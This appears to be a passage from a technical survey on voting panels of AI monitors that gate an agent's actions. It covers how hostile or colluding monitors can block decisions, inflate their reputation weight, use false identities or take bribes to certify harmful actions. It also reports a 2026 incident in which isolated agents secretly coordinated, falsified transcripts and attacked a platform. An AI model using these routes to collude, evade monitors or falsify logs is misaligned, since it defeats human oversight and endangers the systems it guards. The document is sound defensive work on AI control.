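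With f = 1, requiring five votes protects against one hostile monitor and three honest ones that make the same mistake. The wrong ticket misled five honest monitors, two more than this rule can tolerate. Raising q to 6 would allow e = 4, but only if every honest monitor always supported safe actions.

The running example assumes f = 2, which leaves less room. Preventing contradictory certificates takes at least five votes. If one honest monitor's support may be missing (u = 1), a safe action can count on only 7 − 2 − 1 = 4 votes, so no threshold meets both conditions, whatever the value of e. With u = 0, q = 5 works, but e can be at most 2. Setting u = 0 is acceptable in the running example because an honest dissent only sends the request to the person on call, though a panel whose members often disagree would send many requests.

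In general, n must be larger than both 3f + 2u and 2f + e + u. For f = 2 and u = 1, the vote needs at least nine monitors, and nine are also enough for e = 3 when q = 6.

The separate allowances also reduce the number of monitors needed. Counting every mistaken monitor as Byzantine would require n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, which is ten monitors for f = 1 and e = 2. Under He and Yu's conditions, six monitors with q = 4 are enough for the same f and e, even with u = 1.

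### Estimating the allowances

To estimate e and u, the operator runs the whole panel on requests already known to be safe or unsafe. The operator counts how many monitors approve each unsafe request and how many fail to approve each safe one. The estimate of e is the smallest number that the count exceeds on at most a fraction δ of the unsafe requests. The operator estimates u the same way from the counts on safe requests.

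The share measured in a small sample can be too low by chance, so He and Yu calculate an upper confidence limit for the true share and raise e until the limit falls below δ. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for counts of this kind. With 500 unsafe requests, δ = 5% and 95% confidence, the count may exceed e on at most 16 of them.

He and Yu illustrate the method with invented figures for two panels of seven monitors, with f = 1. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2. Blocking harmful actions would then require a threshold of seven votes, but a safe action could count on only four, so no threshold works. For a panel drawn from three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and only q = 5 works. They report no measurements of real panels, so the example is not evidence that mixed panels do better.

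With δ = 5%, the number of mistaken monitors may exceed the allowance on one unsafe request in 20, which is too often for a gate that can approve deleting a database. Verifying a smaller δ takes many more test cases. If the operator tests N unsafe requests and sees no failures, the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

| Unsafe requests tested without a failure | Failure rate that the test can rule out |
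|---|---|
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 3 million | Above one in a million |

The seven independent monitors above would form a wrong certificate in 1.8 cases out of 10,000. To confirm a rate that low, the operator would need to test about 17,000 unsafe requests without a failure. The requests would also have to differ in substance, since 17,000 variants of one firewall template mostly repeat the same trial. He and Yu therefore set aside whole families of tasks to check the estimates. They also suggest letting each estimate expire, typically after 30 days, and discarding it sooner if a model, tool or data source changes.

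Even a large sample is evidence only about requests like the ones in it, and an attacker who can choose the request will look for the rare kind that makes all the monitors err. He and Yu acknowledge that an average over ordinary work gives no guarantee against this. Their formal definition of e covers the worst request in the workload, but their worked calculation measures the share of requests on which too many monitors err, so it supports only the weaker claim about the average.

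### How often language models err together

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately so that a majority vote can override a bug in one version. He and Yu cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson as evidence that separately written versions can still fail together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 12.7% and 33% for random choice. Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the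 same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. So an operator who buys models from two suppliers might get almost the same model from both.

This measure doesn't carry over directly to monitors. A monitor that can only approve or reject a request has just one way to be wrong about it, so two monitors that are wrong about the same request always agree. For a vote, the operator needs to know whether monitors are wrong on the same requests.

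Monitors may also share mistakes with the system they watch. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models. They measured how much each judge's mistakes overlapped with those of the model it judged, beyond what the two models' accuracy would explain. Judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. If the agent in the running example is a family A model, its two family A monitors may be too lenient with it.

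Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. Models from different developers made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups. This suggests that more accurate monitors won't automatically be more independent, although the comparison doesn't establish why the mistakes were more similar.

Later studies measured whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A panel of independent models with the same error rates would have been right on about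 94%.

All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent models. A gate that requires a unanimous vote to delete a database may therefore protect it much less than the operator expects. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings. But the effective number was no higher, at 2.0, on a separate test with clear right answers. The panel's accuracy on that test was 92.7%, below the best model's 95.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and weighting votes by accuracy hardly helped.

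*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included the more recent models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Its judges chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from a general test and 300 from a safety test.

| Panel | General test: correlation, effective number | General test: majority correct | Safety test: correlation, effective number | Safety test: majority correct |
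|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20, 2.8 | 70.5% | 0.29, 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56, 1.4 | 93.3% | 0.60, 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44, 1.9 | 90.0% | 0.41, 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19, 3.8 | 91.5% | 0.25, 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the general test, GPT, Claude and Grok made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as the three Gemini models did. Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that mixing leading and small models gave the most independent information and the highest accuracy. Their results support the accuracy claim only on the safety test, because GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves on the general test.

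Monitors' errors can have a low correlation without providing useful variety. If a strong monitor errs on 8% of cases and a weak one on 34%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.41, even if the weak monitor repeats every mistake the strong one makes. A weak monitor can therefore raise the effective number of monitors just by adding mistakes of its own.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results for legal questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

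None of these studies tested monitors that control real actions, and most of the results concern majority votes, not a five-of-seven rule. Picking the best single model also requires labelled cases, and a single monitor gives no protection if an attacker takes it over. A panel can therefore be worth having even if it is no more accurate than its best member. But the operator shouldn't multiply the members' error rates to estimate how often the panel will fail.

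### Lists of monitors that may fail together

The allowances f, e and u treat all groups of the same size alike. Malkhi and Reiter instead distinguish between such groups by listing the ones that might fail together, called fail-prone sets.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses a grid of monitors to explain why a count may not be enough. The grid has nine monitors, one for each pairing of three model families with three evidence sources. The designer wants the panel to survive a fault in any one family and an error in any one source at the same time. If family A and the ticket, one of the sources, are both unreliable, the five monitors marked "may err" can all be wrong, because each belongs to family A or reads the ticket.

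| | Ticket | Logs | Live configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | May err | May err | May err |
| Family B | May err | Reliable | Reliable |
| Family C | May err | Reliable | Reliable |

If the request is harmful, these five monitors may approve it, and the gate must not act. If the request is safe, the same five may reject it, and the gate must act on the approvals of the other four. No vote threshold can meet both requirements, because five approvals pass any threshold that four pass.

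Unequal weights don't help. There are nine such groups of five, one for each combination of family and source. Each monitor belongs to five of them and is outside the other four, so whatever the weights, the groups that may err outweigh the reliable monitors on average. A rule based on the grid does work, with the gate refusing whenever all the approvals come from one group of five. The four reliable monitors can always get a safe request through, because they never all fit within one of these groups.

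Zanolini's main addition is a separate list for each direction of error. One list contains the sets of monitors that may together approve a harmful action, and the other contains the sets that may together refuse a safe action or stay silent. The distinction matters because a cause that makes monitors too cautious may affect different monitors from one that makes them too lenient. A hostile monitor can fail in either direction, so it belongs in sets on both lists.

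A rule that never approves a harmful action and never blocks a safe one exists only if no wrong-approval set and wrong-refusal set together include every monitor. Suppose two such sets did. Everyone in the wrong-refusal set might refuse a safe request, leaving only the other monitors to approve it. Those monitors would all belong to the wrong-approval set, so they might also approve a harmful request together. The gate would receive the same approvals in both cases, so any rule would decide one of them wrongly.

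If the condition holds, the designer can choose from a range of rules. The most permissive safe rule approves an action unless all the monitors that approved it belong to a single wrong-approval set. The strictest rule that never blocks a safe action approves only when every monitor outside some wrong-refusal set has approved. The permissive rule depends only on the wrong-approval list, so it suits a designer who understands wrong approvals better than wrong refusals.

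These conditions agree with He and Yu's where the two overlap. If any f + e monitors may wrongly approve and any f + u may wrongly refuse, one set of each kind cannot cover the whole panel as long as n > 2f + e + u. He and Yu's other condition, n > 3f + 2u, is needed to prevent contradictory certificates. Zanolini does not need it because he assumes that each check has one right answer and that a single gate sends every monitor the same request.

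In the running example, all five language models may misread a ticket, so they form a wrong-approval set. The two family A models may lose their provider, so they form a wrong-refusal set. Neither set includes the rule engine or the detector, so requiring an approval from at least one of those two can protect the gate.

That rule fails if the panel must also tolerate one hostile monitor. A hostile rule engine could join the five mistaken language models in approving a harmful change. A hostile detector could reject a safe change that the other six approve. The gate would receive the same six approvals in both cases, so no rule could decide both correctly. Adding a third monitor that is not a language model solves this. With eight monitors and f = 1, the gate can require five approvals, at least two of them from the three monitors that are not language models.

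In Zanolini's tests on payment approvals, a rule that counted evidence sources worked better than one that counted votes. But no rule for the language models alone could have withstood every measured attack. Adding a rule engine made such a rule possible.

### Choosing a varied panel and testing it

Using different model families is the easiest way to add variety to the panel, but the measured benefit is small. In Kohli's main test, the error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9, and the smaller panel explains only part of that drop. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlation within families on one dataset but not on another. Using different suppliers still protects the panel from an outage or a bad update at one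 company. The operator should avoid filling the panel with models from the agent's own family.

Giving monitors different sources of evidence addresses the error in the ticket more directly. A monitor that reads the database host's configuration, or the company's list of production systems, doesn't depend on what someone typed into the ticket. Each source must contain enough information to answer the question on its own, or the monitor that reads it will have to guess.

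This arrangement conflicts with He and Yu's design, in which every vote covers the same evidence. The gate could resolve the conflict by issuing one list of all the sources' digests. Each monitor would sign that list along with the name of the source it read. Splitting the evidence also leaves fewer monitors reading each source. With seven monitors and three sources, at least one source has at most two readers, so two hostile monitors could misreport it unopposed.

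Checks that don't use a language model can't misread a ticket the way language models do. A rule engine can look up the database's address to check whether it is in production. But it can apply only the rules that someone has written, and it will be wrong if the list of production systems is out of date. Rule engines are suited to checking the facts that decide whether an action is harmful, while language models or people can judge whether a change is out of proportion to the problem. People are also useful monitors, but they are slow and may believe the same wrong ticket.

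He and Yu propose testing each kind of variety separately. The operator changes only the model family, for example, or only the evidence source, and runs the old and new panels on the same cases. The operator fixes the voting threshold beforehand and includes cases in which a shared source is wrong. The operator then compares how many monitors approve the same unsafe request, because average accuracy can improve while large joint failures remain just as common. The operator should also check that u hasn't risen, since a more varied panel may disagree more often about safe requests.

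Suppose both panels judge the same 300 unsafe requests, and five or more monitors wrongly approve 15 requests on the old panel but only 3 requests on the new one. An improvement that large is unlikely to be luck, but at 95% confidence the new panel's true rate of wrong certificates could be as high as 2.6%.

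## When monitors work together against the scheme

The five language models that misread the ticket agreed by accident, but an attacker who controls several monitors can coordinate their votes and wait for a request where those votes matter most.

### What each size of coalition can do

The table covers seven monitors and a threshold of five votes. The last column gives the chance that the coalition can complete its certificate for an unsafe request because enough honest monitors wrongly approve it. This assumes each honest monitor makes that mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others.

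| Members | What they can do without honest mistakes | Honest mistakes needed for a wrong certificate | Chance of those mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 4 of 6 | 0.13% |
| 2 | Nothing | 3 of 5 | 0.9% |
| 3 | Block every certificate, or create two conflicting ones if the honest monitors split two against two | 2 of 4 | 5.2% |
| 4 | Block every certificate, or create two conflicting ones if the honest monitors disagree at all | 1 of 3 | 27% |
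| 5 or more | Certify anything | None | 100% |

Three colluding monitors can block decisions by not voting, because the other four are too few to reach a decision. Producing conflicting certificates is harder, because the coalition must also keep the honest monitors divided, for example by having the agent send them different requests.

Two hostile monitors are within the limit of f = 2, yet they make a wrong certificate nearly 50 times as likely as with seven honest monitors. The real figures are probably worse than those in the table, because honest monitors make some of the same mistakes and the attacker can pick a request they find hard to judge.

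### Which acts leave proof

Two conflicting certificates are proof of misbehavior, because at least three monitors must have signed both. Hostile monitors can also block a decision by staying silent, which leaves almost no proof because it looks like an outage.

The signed votes behind a wrong approval prove only what each monitor decided. The record looks the same whether five monitors colluded to approve the public firewall rule or five honest ones believed a false ticket. To prove that they coordinated, an investigator needs other evidence, such as their messages or a colluding monitor that exposes the others.

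*STAKE* (2026), a protocol against double spending by a colluding majority, uses such defectors. It requires honest participants to identify both the attackers and the defectors among them, so that incentives can apply to each group. By its formula, one defector is enough to stop three attackers among seven participants from creating conflicting decisions, and two are enough to stop five. When there are three attackers and the other four participants split evenly, each certificate has exactly five votes, so losing one vote invalidates it. But a defector that withholds its vote can't undo a block.

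### A slow attack on the scores

Where scores determine voting weight, a coalition can gain power without breaking the protocol. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) uses the term "on-off attack" for honest behaviour that builds trust before misuse. *MiniRep* (2026) gives an example in which three malicious language-model agents have built up enough weight to outvote seven honest ones.

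If the operator scores monitors by agreement with the majority, the coalition can also lower the scores of honest monitors. Suppose each monitor's weight equals its score, which is a moving average with γ = 0.1. A certificate needs two-thirds of the total weight. Two hostile monitors join with scores of 0.5. After 16 correct votes in a row, both score about 0.9, the same as the five honest monitors.

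The two then wait for requests that divide the honest monitors. Each time, three honest monitors correctly reject the request and two wrongly approve it. The coalition also approves, which turns a three-to-two majority for rejection into a four-to-three majority for approval. Approval has only 57% of the weight, so no certificate forms and the request goes to the person on call. But the scoring rule counts the three correct monitors as wrong.

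| Disputed requests in a row | Score of each coalition member | Score of each correct monitor | Coalition's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 40% |

After four disputed requests, two hostile monitors hold more than a third of the weight, so the voting guarantee no longer holds. Together with the two mistaken monitors, they can now certify the next harmful request. If the operator suspends any monitor whose score falls below 0.5, all three monitors that were right will be suspended after six disputed requests in a row.

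Ordinary requests between the disputed ones let the correct monitors recover. If all seven monitors agree on the ordinary requests, the coalition's long-run share stays above a third only if more than a third of all requests are disputed. An attacker who also controls the agent could submit that many borderline requests. The operator can prevent the attack by scoring disputed requests against the verdict of the person on call instead of the majority's verdict.

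Johnson's argument for reputation weights assumes that honest agents already hold most of the weight. Johnson adds that a majority by headcount is not enough, because a few malicious agents with a large enough head start in reputation could keep honest ones from outweighing them. Fast reputation decay adds to the risk, because honest agents lose influence when they are inactive for a while.

Experiments in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) suggest that such a system may give little warning before it fails. Agents rated one another, and some gave honest agents the lowest possible rating. The system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while these slanderers were a clear minority, but it came to flag nearly all honest agents as the slanderers approached half the raters.

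A single monitor can also protect its score by mixing good and bad behaviour. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a Beta-type score for agents that report rule violations. An agent that files one valid report for every two false ones can keep a positive score indefinitely. In a harsher version, an agent whose reports are false half the time settles at 0.25, the score it would get if each false report counted three times. A score like this measures the average quality of reports, so it gives little indication of whether the false reports were the ones that mattered.

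### False identities and new names

An attacker may find it easier to create monitors than to corrupt existing ones. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can practically always pose as several. In the running example, the operator is that authority and decides which keys to register. An attacker who gets three keys registered can block every decision, even if all three belong to one program.

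Checking that the monitors have different keys is not enough to show that they are independent. *Bandwidth Fee Mechanisms for Certified Transaction Dissemination* (2026) points out that a validator is identified by a public key, not a machine, and that members of a coalition can share their keys or let one another sign remotely. These signatures look the same as independent ones. The operator therefore has to find out who owns each monitor, who can change its software and who can use its key. No company or administrator should control more than two of the seven. If all five language models run under one hosting account, whoever controls that account may be able to form a certificate alone.

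A monitor with a bad record may also return under a new name. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls this whitewashing. Under the Beta rule, a newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, so any monitor with a lower score gains by re-registering.

*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) simulated a market in which each attacker gave one unfair rating and opened a new account the next day. The Beta reputation system was vulnerable because its filter for unfair ratings was more likely to reject an honest buyer's long record than the attackers' many single ratings. The other trust models tested withstood the attack.

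In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied the problem as a repeated game. If players can change names freely, they can cheat, discard the name and start again. One remedy is to treat every newcomer badly until it builds a record, so that players lose by changing names. This also penalises honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better once players occasionally make mistakes. An entry fee lets the group trust newcomers from the start but keeps out honest ones who cannot afford it.

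One proposed certificate would give each person a single permanent pseudonym per community without revealing who they are. For seven known monitors, the operator can get the same effect by noting who owns each key and carrying the owner's track record over to any replacement. A newcomer should have no vote until it has passed a trial on real requests.

In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) concludes that activity limits and penalties larger than rewards work only if identities cost something. Prost also proposes ranking participants by the weakest of several signals, so that inflating one signal doesn't help. In simulations on synthetic data, fake identities and collusion rings lost rank once they went beyond a small scale, but the ranking of honest accounts also became less accurate. An operator could apply the weakest-signal rule by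 requiring each monitor to do well separately on planted cases, later outcomes and attendance.

### Bribes and the p + ε attack

An attacker can bribe a monitor's owner, if the owner will accept money, instead of breaking into the monitor. A history of Ethereum's Casper protocol published by the Ethereum Foundation (2016) traces this "bribing attacker" model to 2014. A promise of payment changes what each choice is worth to the participants, and so can change which outcome is stable.

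In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) credits Andrew Miller with the idea for a bribe that may cost the attacker nothing. Suppose each monitor's owner earns P = $10 if the monitor votes with the majority and nothing otherwise. The firewall change is harmful, so the monitors should reject it. The attacker makes a binding promise to pay P + ε, here $11, to every owner whose monitor approves the change, but only if the majority rejects it.

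| | You reject | You approve |
|---|---|---|
| Most others reject | $10 | $11 |
| Most others approve | $0 | $10 |

Approving pays more in both rows. If every owner chooses the higher payment, the majority approves and the attacker pays nothing. The owners don't have to believe that the attack will work, because the attacker bears the cost if it fails.

With seven monitors, at most three can approve while the majority rejects, so the attacker needs only $33 to back the promise. If voters in the minority also lose a $1,000 deposit, the promise must exceed $1,010 per owner, and the attacker needs just over $3,030. The attacker still pays nothing if the attack succeeds. Buterin suggests that if deposits are large enough, people may be willing to assume that no attacker has the funds. That assumption is unsafe when an attacker with a few thousand dollars could expose a customer database.

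Buterin also considers letting the next round of voting decide who was right in the current one. An attacker would then have to corrupt later rounds as well. But if owners expect even one future round to be corrupt, they have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the rounds before it.

The free version of the attack works only because the owners are paid for agreeing with the majority. If their pay depends on planted cases and later outcomes, voting with a corrupted majority earns nothing by itself, and the attacker has to pay real bribes. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) gives a related warning that an attack costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed. Five colluding monitors would form the majority, so the two honest ones would be penalized for disagreeing.

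### When a deposit deters

A deposit deters a member of a coalition only if the expected loss exceeds that member's share of the gain. With a deposit D, a probability p of losing it, and a gain G that c members share equally, the condition is

pD > G/c

Suppose an attack gains $300,000, split equally among the colluding monitors, and each monitor has deposited $50,000. Three monitors that create conflicting certificates are almost sure to lose their deposits, but each gains $100,000, so the attack is still profitable. Five monitors that jointly approve a harmful change gain $60,000 each. If the chance of proving that they colluded is 10%, only a deposit above $600,000 each would deter them. When monitors block decisions by staying silent, the chance of proving collusion may be close to zero, and then no realistic deposit is large enough.

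The owners may also have other reasons to want the attack to fail, such as their own data in the database, but these deter them less than the size of their potential loss suggests. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that bribing blockchain miners can cost less than they would lose from a successful attack, because each small miner barely affects the result. For example, if an owner would lose $100,000 from a successful attack, but their vote raises its chance of success by only two percentage points, voting for it carries an expected loss of $2,000. One vote out of seven usually matters more than one miner among thousands, so the effect should be weaker on a small panel.

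All of this describes the choices of people and companies. Bribes and fines affect a language model's votes only through whoever controls the model. If the model pursues a goal of its own, the owner's deposit may not affect how it votes.

An incident in July 2026 offers some indirect evidence on whether individual penalties deter AI systems. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group.

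The prospect of individual failure therefore did not reliably stop the agents from cooperating. But some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have felt they had little to lose. The agents were also not monitors and had no deposits at stake.

### Isolation has to be tested

The incident is stronger evidence about isolation. The agents communicated through a shared repository that they could install software from and that did not separate different users' activity. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

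Coordination also developed without an outside organiser. One agent sent about 10% of all task assignments on the message board during its active periods, and other agents passed work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from the first agent, directly or indirectly.

Monitors that run in separate sandboxes may still be able to communicate through services they share, such as caches, logs and software repositories. The operator should list every shared service and close any that lets one monitor leave data for another. The operator should then test the separation by trying to pass a harmless message between the monitors' hosts, and repeat the test whenever the software changes.

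Logs may also be incomplete or falsified. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A small fraction of the communication was missing from the data, and there was so much data that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. The operator should store records of votes and network traffic where the monitors cannot change them. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

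### Secret votes and rotation

Hiding votes until everyone has voted doesn't stop monitors from voting for a verdict they agreed on beforehand. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) suggests anonymous voting as a partial defence against collusion and coercion. A briber who can't find out how each monitor voted doesn't know whom to pay.

Signed votes make bribery harder to prevent, because a monitor's owner can use the signature to prove to the briber how the monitor voted. Anonymous votes would remove that proof, but they would also prevent the operator from scoring monitors or proving that one signed twice. For a small panel, holding monitors accountable is probably more important than this protection against bribery.

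Replacing monitors regularly gives a coalition less time to prepare. But at 1,000 requests a day, the 16 correct votes in the scoring example take about 23 minutes, so monthly rotation would not interrupt them. Each replacement also gives a hostile monitor another chance to join. Rotation helps most when new monitors gain influence slowly and the operator checks who owns them.

### Looking for coordinated votes

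The voting policies in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* assume that validators apply their criteria faithfully, so the paper recommends looking for anomalies in validators' verdicts as a separate defence. An obvious check is to count how often two monitors make the same mistake.

Suppose two monitors each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe requests. Over 1,000 such requests, if their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve the same request about 10 times. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured among nine language models, the expected number is about 45. A coalition that adds ten joint approvals raises this to 55, which is about one and a half standard deviations above the expected number. A panel of seven has 21 pairs, so one or two pairs would probably show an excess that large by chance. The coalition may need only one harmful approval, which counting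 shared errors would never detect.

A more direct check is to give the same request and evidence to a fresh, isolated copy of each monitor that approved a harmful action. If the copies also approve it, the cause may be an honest shared mistake. If they reject it repeatedly, someone may have tampered with the live monitors, or the monitors may have communicated with each other. This check can't detect a model that was hostile before the operator copied it, or malicious instructions in the evidence that mislead both the monitor and its copy.

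Planted cases have a similar limit, since a coalition that attacks only a few chosen requests can judge the planted ones correctly. These checks can identify monitors that deserve a closer look, but a statistical pattern alone does not justify taking a monitor's deposit.

### Random panels

If the operator draws a new panel for each request, a coalition can't know in advance which of its members will vote together. Suppose the pool has 21 monitors, of which six are faulty, and the gate draws seven. The chance of drawing exactly k faulty ones is

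C(6, k) × C(15, 7 − k) / C(21, 7)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and C(21, 7) is 116,280.

| Faulty monitors on the panel | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 70.1% |
| 3 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 5.9% |
| 5 or 6 | 0.6% |

A panel has three or more faulty monitors about 30% of the time, even though faulty monitors make up less than a third of the pool. At 1,000 requests a day, a coalition of them could block about 300 requests and send them all to the person on call. It would control about five or six panels a day outright.

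Mistakes by honest monitors also raise the risk that a panel certifies an unsafe request. A random panel does so about 0.6% of the time if honest monitors never err, and about 3.7% of the time if each independently approves 10% of unsafe requests. Most of the increase comes from panels with three or four faulty members, which need only one or two mistaken votes from honest members to certify the request.

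Even if honest monitors make no mistakes, an attacker who can resubmit a request to a new panel each time has about an even chance of drawing a panel they fully control within 125 attempts. The gate should therefore send a rejected request, or a slightly altered version of it, back to the same panel or to a person.

The draw must also be unpredictable until the agent has fixed its request. Otherwise the agent could reword the request to get a favourable panel, as it could under the selection rules of He and Yu. Voting should start immediately after the draw because an attacker may be able to bribe or hijack the chosen monitors.

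False identities weaken the method further. If the attacker in this example uses them to add six monitors to the pool, 12 of the 27 are faulty. The chance that a panel has three or more faulty monitors rises from 30% to 70%, and the chance of five or more rises from 0.6% to 11%.

Random panels work better when faulty monitors are rare. With three in the original pool of 21, all three are on the same panel 2.6% of the time, and even then they can't form a certificate unless honest monitors make mistakes. If six may be faulty, the operator can have all 21 monitors vote and require 14 votes. Six faulty monitors then can't block a decision that all the honest ones support, or create conflicting certificates. However, each decision takes three times as many model calls.
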